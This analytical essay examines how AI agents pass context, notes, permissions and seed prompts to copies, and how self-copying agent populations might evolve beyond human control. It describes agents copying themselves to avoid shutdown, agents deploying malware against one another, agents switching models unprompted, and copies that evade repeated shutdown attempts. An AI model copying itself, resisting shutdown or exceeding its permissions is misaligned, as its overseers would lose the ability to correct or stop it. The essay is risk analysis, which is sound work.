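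A fork inherits the whole conversation, along with the parent's system prompt, tools and model. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks where another subagent would need too much background, or for trying several approaches from the same point. When a task needs the same context, a fork is also cheaper than a fresh subagent because its first request reuses the parent's cached computation. Users therefore have a financial reason to choose forks, the widest bottleneck, for these tasks, regardless of the quality of the history passed on.

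Forks don't build up long lineages because a fork can't start another fork. Only a fork's final result returns to the parent's conversation, but that result can influence the parent and any forks the parent starts later. If one fork wrongly concludes that a test is faulty, its report enters the main conversation, and every later fork inherits the report. Claude Code marks a subagent's report as carrying no authority from the user and scans it for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. The scan doesn't remove anything or assess whether the content is malicious.

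Subagents that start without any earlier conversation can still inherit from one another through files. A user can give a type of subagent its own memory folder, which lasts across conversations. Claude Code then loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of that folder's MEMORY.md, whichever is shorter, into each new subagent of that type. A new code reviewer in a project would then start with notes from earlier reviewers.

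Child agents inherit authority more reliably than memory. If the user has let the main conversation run without asking for approval, Claude Code runs subagents in the same mode and ignores any stricter mode in their definitions. Permission can also pass upwards, because a lasting permission that the user grants to a background subagent applies to the whole session. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that child agents in Codex, the company's coding agent, also inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which limits what they can reach, and any approval settings the user has changed during the session. In the bookshop, this would be like launching an agent with the original prompt and no notes, but with the £500 check still switched off.

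OpenAI uses subagents because exploration notes, test logs and similar clutter can make a long session less reliable. But according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, an app built on Codex can also fork a stored conversation, which copies its whole history into a new thread, and can drop the most recent turns from a thread. A researcher could combine the two commands to make copies that inherit different lengths of the same history, which would be useful for the missing experiment. An app can also reopen an old thread under a different model. Codex then issues a warning and gives the model a one-time instruction about the switch. This situation is much like that of Menon and colleagues' takeover managers, whose resistance to inherited drift varied from model to model.

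OpenClaw's subagents start clean by default, except those attached to a chat thread, which normally inherit the transcript. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* advises agents to use such forks sparingly. If the transcript exceeds a size limit, OpenClaw starts a clean subagent even when the parent asked for a fork. In a fork, the new task comes after the inherited history, and OpenClaw treats earlier task messages as background. This can help keep full-state copies, like those of the bookshop agent, from all trying to finish the same order, but it depends on the model keeping the new task separate from the background.

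### Renewal with a fixed mission

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes almost the reverse of an editable SOUL.md. Each agent is an ordinary operating-system process with a mission text that the system sets at startup and the agent can't change. As its context fills up, the agent can replace itself with a new instance of the same program, with the same mission and an empty context. Files survive the replacement, as do environment variables, which are short pieces of named text attached to the process where the agent can leave notes on its progress.

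The mission therefore stays fixed during renewal, while the notes can drift. If a Quine agent ran the bookshop, each new instance would see the £500 rule as the owner wrote it, but might also see a claim in the progress notes that the owner no longer minds. Chen found that a rule in an unchanged system prompt prevented violations after compaction, which suggests that the agent would usually follow the rule. However, Menon and colleagues found that some models followed an inherited record over the prompt.

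In one of Ke's tests, an agent renewed itself nine times while searching 178,000 tokens of conversation for a particular passage. The design succeeded on all eight samples, while loading the whole text at once failed on five. Ke presents the tests as demonstrations. The agents that could renew themselves also read the text in pieces, and the shorter samples needed no renewal, so a clean context may not explain all of the difference.

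Quine agents can also start children, which increases the number of agents, unlike renewal. The parent writes each child's mission. Ke is inconsistent about what children inherit. In one passage they receive the parent's context history, but elsewhere they start with an empty context.

| Copy or restart | Parent's conversation | What else it receives | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenClaw session | No | Startup files as last edited, recent notes, searchable older notes | Usually the user |
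| OpenClaw subagent, isolated | No | Startup files and a task | Agent |
| OpenClaw subagent, forked | Yes | Startup files and a task | Agent |
| Claude Code subagent | No | Its own prompt, a task, permissions, usually CLAUDE.md | Agent or user |
| Claude Code fork | Yes | The parent's system prompt, tools and model | Agent or user |
| Forked Codex thread | Yes | A new identifier | User, through an app |
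| Quine renewal | No | The same mission, environment variables and files | Agent |

### Identities that move between programs

An agent's identity can move from one program to another. Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, can import an OpenClaw agent. It copies SOUL.md and the skills, and converts MEMORY.md and USER.md into its own memory entries. It also merges OpenClaw's patterns for approved commands into its own list of allowed commands, so permission to run those commands can move along with the notes. OpenClaw imports more cautiously, putting notes from Codex, Claude Code and Hermes into separate folders that the agent can search but doesn't load at startup.

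Some people transfer chatbot personas between conversations by hand. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes users, many of them on Reddit, whose chatbots had taken on personas with similar mystical themes. Most cases involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users shared texts, known as seeds, meant to bring out such a persona in a fresh conversation.

These texts are seed prompts that a parent conversation helped to write, so they can carry over some of what that conversation acquired. Because people decide whether to repost them, a text that persuades its readers to share it will spread even if the persona does its users no good, which is roughly what makes the personas parasitic.

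Lopez's examples can't show how much the seed texts matter. People are more likely to post about a striking persona than about a seed that did nothing, and nobody has counted the failures. Similar personas also emerged in GPT-4o without a seed, which would be recurrence from the same weights. Testing their effect would require running the seeds on other models, and running unrelated texts of the same length on GPT-4o.

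### Families of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and models derived from it inherit those changes. Developers publish open models on Hugging Face, and many name the model they started from, so researchers can reconstruct family trees. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Models in the same family shared more traits than unrelated models did, but two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent.

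If mutations were random, sibling models would be less alike than parent and child, because siblings differ by two sets of changes and a child differs from its parent by only one. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings are more alike, and conclude that mutations here are fast and directed. Licences drifted towards more permissive terms, often in violation of the parent's licence, and models shifted from supporting many languages to supporting only English. Developers who respond to the same demands would make the same changes independently, just as lenient owners could produce similar habits in agents that inherited nothing from each other.

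Laufer and colleagues measured traits from metadata and developers' descriptions. A licence or a list of languages can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, so the results don't give a value of b for behaviour, but they do confirm that long lineages of altered weights exist. An agent started fresh from one of these models inherits the changes from its ancestors' fine-tuning.

### Who chooses the copies

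People choose most of the copies that last. Owners decide which workspaces to duplicate, Reddit users decide which seeds to post, and developers decide which models to fine-tune. Agents can still evolve when people make these choices, but the selection is hard to measure because the reasons seldom appear in the files. An owner may have copied an agent because it was good at its job or because its folder was first on the list.

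Products now leave more of the choice to agents when the copies are temporary. Claude can start forks on its own by default. Claude Code allows 20 subagents to run at once by default and doesn't limit the total over a session. OpenClaw prompts the agent in its main session to delegate anything more involved than a direct reply. According to its spring 2026 documentation, Codex started subagents only when the user asked, though developers using OpenAI's API can turn on a mode that lets the main agent start a tree of them.

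Most of these helpers have few descendants or none. Claude Code limits nesting to three layers by default and deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days. Subagents affect later agents mainly through the reports they return and the files they change, which a count of copies does not include.

Even a complete record of copies would leave the cause of a change uncertain. Suppose a survey found that bookshop agents now ask their owners about large orders less often than a year ago. The agents might have inherited this habit through their notes, or their owners might have preferred to copy agents that didn't interrupt them. A new model might also have made every agent less likely to ask, since an owner can switch models while keeping the same OpenClaw workspace.

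## Scenarios of agents copying themselves outside human control

People usually choose which agents get copied, and an owner who dislikes an agent's habits can decline to copy it. If an agent began copying itself without permission and nobody stopped it, that check would disappear. The agents that made the most copies would become the most common, whether or not they were useful. Whether they would get better at copying over generations depends on what each copy inherits.

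### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that Lewontin's three conditions already hold for AI. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or partners who can return favours. He doubts that those circumstances will hold between people and far more capable AIs.

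*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the AIs have selfish feelings. An AI that helps people build smarter but less interpretable AIs counts as selfish, even if everyone involved is pleased with it. The argument therefore applies even if no agent escapes human control. Competing companies and governments would adopt whichever agents worked best, and Hendrycks expects those to be deceptive and power-seeking.

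In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but that these conditions are minimal. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. Engineers redesign AI systems in large jumps, with some idea of what each change will do, and companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people decide what to keep. They compare this to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select hard for docility. They add that competition doesn't have to erode safety, since airlines have competed partly on their safety records and flying has become much safer. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and is harder to understand.

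An AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that an agent that pretends in order to protect its selfish aims must already have those aims, so selection has not explained them. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks, but the aims could come from something other than selection. The bookshop agent, for example, stopped asking about large orders because of one busy Christmas.

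Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, they could begin to evolve as wild organisms do, provided there is also a source of variation. Bottleneck width largely determines whether there is such a source.

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI agents are close to copying themselves outside human control. Their 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises on its own in an open environment. They argue that the two can blur when anyone can copy and modify open models and agent templates, because users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry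 replies that this is still breeding. He argues that our crops and dogs also came from countless medieval farmers with different tastes, and that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that even careful breeders can only test how a complex AI behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that this was true of all breeding until recently. Boudry mainly argues there that a gene has interests, in a manner of speaking, because its future numbers depend on what it does, whereas a language model gains nothing by deceiving a user because its propagation doesn't depend on the outcome. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mostly about how near the danger is.

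### A population of fresh starts

Suppose the bookshop agent drifts further. Alongside the note "owner happy with large orders, no need to ask", it now has one that reads "keep spare copies running so that orders never stop". It therefore starts twenty copies of itself, and nobody shuts them down. Its weights are sound, in that the same model launched with the original seed prompt orders books, asks before spending more than £500 and doesn't usually copy itself.

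If all twenty are fresh starts, they receive the weights and the original prompt but neither note. They ask before large orders and have no particular reason to copy themselves. The population keeps growing only if enough of them independently decide to do so. If a fraction q of fresh starts do, and each of those makes k copies, the average agent makes q × k copies. With k at 20 and q at 1 per cent, that average is 0.2, and the founder's copying produces about 25 agents in all before it dies out. With q at 10 per cent, the average is 2, and the tenth generation has more than 10,000 agents.

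The population grows when q, the fraction of fresh starts that repeat the founder's step, is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of copies each such agent makes. Restarting from weights therefore protects less as copying gets easier. With a thousand copies per agent, the population would hold steady if one fresh start in a thousand repeated the founder's step.

The founder's drift is lost in either case. Any copying that continues is recurrence, caused by the weights, the seed prompt and the circumstances, so a fresh start is only as safe as those three things. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), the computer scientist Xudong Pan and colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". If the seed prompt contained a line like that, q could be close to 1, because every new agent would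 read it.

When an agent's copies restart from its weights alone, they inherit nothing it learned while running. The hundredth generation would therefore spread no faster than the first under the same conditions.

Copies with the same weights can still come into conflict. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of one Claude model had to port shared software to different programming languages and deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The agents did not reproduce, since the malware was not a copy of them, but the experiment suggests that copies restarted from weights and given different tasks might fight over the machines they share.

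### A population of full-state copies

If the founder instead passes on everything, all twenty copies begin with the note about spare copies. How many act on it depends on the model. In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment, GPT-5.1 inherited almost none of its predecessor's drift, while Qwen3-235B drifted further than its predecessor had. Copying may continue even with a fairly resistant model, because the population holds steady if just one copy in twenty makes twenty more.

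Each copy adds its own notes, which its offspring inherit, so useful changes can accumulate through selection. Suppose each agent's line normally doubles every four days, and one of the twenty agents learns to double its line every two. After four weeks, that agent's line has 16,384 members, while each of the other nineteen has 128. About 87 per cent of the population now has the faster method, so the next improvement will probably arise in an agent that already has it. If each copy had instead restarted from the weights, the discovery would have been lost with the agent that made it.

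Organisms mostly wait for random mutations to produce something useful. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, and Steels calls the potential speed of this evolution "deeply alarming". Nobody has measured that speed in agents that inherit runtime state. Boudry estimates that a general drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection, and elsewhere puts it at millions. At three days a generation, a thousand generations would take about eight years and a million about 8,000. But Hintze's lineage needed only 107 steps to play its block game perfectly, so a narrow skill could appear long before a general drive.

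The first few generations inherit nearly all of the founder's drift. After that, selection preserves only the part that causes copying. Every surviving line needs something like the note about spare copies. The note about large orders makes no difference to an agent without a bookshop, so it can disappear the next time an agent tidies its files, as can the original purpose of keeping the shelves filled. The population might eventually consist of agents that are good at making copies and do little else, which isn't what the founder was trying to achieve. Hintze makes a similar point in a note to AI models that read the paper, asking them not to make themselves evolve, partly because after enough generations their descendants would no longer be them.

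This population would also have the feedback loop that Boudry finds missing in current models. Whether an agent left descendants would depend on what it had learned to do, and its descendants would inherit what it had learned. Agents restarted from weights lack this loop for anything they learn while running, however long they go on copying themselves.

Full inheritance also has disadvantages for the lineage. The note about the wholesaler's double-counted delivery is useless to a copy on a machine that handles no invoices. Old passwords stop working, and a mistaken conclusion in an early agent's notes reaches all its descendants. Unless the agents tidied their notes, each generation would have to read more of this material than the last.

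### A population that writes its own seeds

In the third population, each parent passes on only a seed prompt that it writes for its offspring. The founder has 500 tokens to fill and no reason to treat "no need to ask" as an error, so it may well rewrite the note as a standing rule that orders need no approval. The drift, which a fresh start would have discarded with the notes, then becomes part of the prompt from which every descendant starts.

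If later agents copy the seed word for word, they all inherit the founder's drift, but their own drift doesn't accumulate across generations. Suppose again that the threshold for asking rises by £200 over each working life, and that the founder wrote its final £700 into the seed. If its descendants pass that seed on unchanged, each of them starts at £700 and ends at £900. If each agent instead updates the figure to match its own practice, the threshold keeps rising from one generation to the next, as it does with full-state copies.

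Organisms have nothing quite like this choice. A mouse cannot decide which of its genes or chemical marks go into an egg, although natural selection has shaped the process over a long time. An agent could decide in a single generation, and it might have a motive. Most goals are easier to achieve if someone is still pursuing them later, so an agent that plans ahead has reason to want successors with the same goal and to copy that goal exactly. Boudry considers this kind of reasoning weak and speculative, and says that current systems don't want anything beyond what people program into them. If so, what the founder writes will reflect its training and the wording of its instructions more than any plan. In Hao and Ho's experiment, fine-tuning shifted which parts of itself a model chose to keep, which fits that view fairly well.

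Exact copying would limit the population's evolution. In Hintze's frozen populations, blind selection switched off mutation, and an agent that cared about its goal could do the same on purpose. It could also copy only the goal word for word and let its notes on how to get things done change between generations. Similarly, in Hintze's most successful lineage, the table of moves varied while the copying instructions stayed mostly the same.

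If the goal is bad, this mixture may be worse for people than either extreme, because the founder's drift would stay fixed while the skills for acting on it improved. Boudry and Friederich argue that if AIs planned their own evolution, selection would no longer be blind, and they see no reason to expect it to favour selfishness. That seems right about what selection would add, but their argument doesn't address a bad goal the founder started with. They also acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other kinds of catastrophe.

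Descendants that inherit exactly the same text may still pursue different goals. "Keep the shelves filled" is a clear instruction in a bookshop, but an agent with no shelves has to decide what it means. Two descendants in different places could therefore act on it quite differently. The founder can reduce the ambiguity by writing more, but a longer seed also gives later agents more to reinterpret.

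The assumption that all three populations keep the same weights may not hold. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that agents tested by the AI security lab Irregular changed their own underlying model without being told to. An agent that changes its model but keeps its files does the opposite of a fresh start, which keeps the model and discards the files. Its notes would survive, but a reset would return it to a different model's trained behaviour.

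### Stopping a population that copies itself

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control of an evolving AI would select for the ability to evade that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This requires survivors to pass on whatever saved them. Suppose ten of a thousand copies happen to have acquired a habit that lets them survive attempts to shut the population down. The first attempt removes 95 per cent of the others, the survivors grow back to a thousand, and people try again.

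| Share of copies with the habit | Full-state copies | Fresh starts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | 1% | 1% |
| After the first attempt | 17% | 17% |
| After growing back | 17% | 1% |
| After the second attempt | 80% | 17% |

The first attempt removes about 94 per cent of the copies in both populations. The second removes 94 per cent of the fresh starts but only 79 per cent of the full-state copies. A third would remove less than a fifth of the full-state copies. If the agents write their own seeds, the results fall between those for fresh starts and full-state copies, depending on whether the seeds include the habit.

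Copies restarted from weights are also easier to deal with because anything people learn from examining one copy probably applies to the rest. Each restart returns the agent to the model's trained behaviour, including norms like those that largely survived compaction in Chen's tests.

Restarting every copy from the same weights is a disadvantage if the weights themselves are unsound. Every copy then has the same fault, and shutting down the worst agents in each generation doesn't help, because their replacements have it too. People would need to replace the weights, which is hard to do in copies they don't control. With inherited state, some lineages might drift back towards harmless behaviour, but selection in an uncontrolled population would favour them only if they also left more copies.

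Boudry thinks that even a feral population that evolves need not be a catastrophe. Defenders and the writers of computer viruses have been in an arms race for decades, and neither side has won for good. Parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to hunt down the feral ones, and notes that today's AIs, unlike the virus behind COVID-19, have no long history of selection in the wild. These comparisons are most convincing for replicators that change blindly, as parasites do, rather than by writing instructions for their offspring. Boudry acknowledges one exception among species that do plan, early humans, who drove several large animals to extinction.

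### Recorded cases up to December 2026

Agents have copied themselves in tests, in some cases without an instruction to do so. Müller and colleagues cite Pan's work as self-replication "without explicit prompting". Judging by the example that Wired quotes, though, the models were told to keep themselves from being killed, which gave them a reason to copy themselves even if nobody suggested copying as the method. That is different from an agent that starts copying itself during an unrelated task, such as ordering books. In Air and colleagues' chain of three copies, every copy also received the original prompt.

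Nobody appears to have confirmed a case of a deployed agent copying itself unprompted and continuing to run outside human control. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) distinguishes full escape, which was still "hypothetical but perhaps nearby", from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment, both of which have happened. Its main example of what has happened is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of agents earlier that year.

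Models' ability to copy themselves is advancing quickly. Three days after Sourbut's article, Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. GLM-5.2 had replicated from start to finish in simplified tests. Small replicators that carry their own weights might follow soon after, though Zhou and Freeman expect them to be slow, with their numbers taking days to double.

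If a real case occurs, what each copy received will be more useful for judging the danger than the number of copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, using measurable thresholds. Bottleneck width would be a natural measure. Investigators could compare the copies' seed prompts with the original and check whether one agent's notes turn up in its descendants. If a thousand agents had identical prompts and no notes in common, that would suggest fresh starts, and investigators should then examine the weights and the prompt. If agents shared notes within each branch but the notes differed between branches, the population would already have heritable variation.
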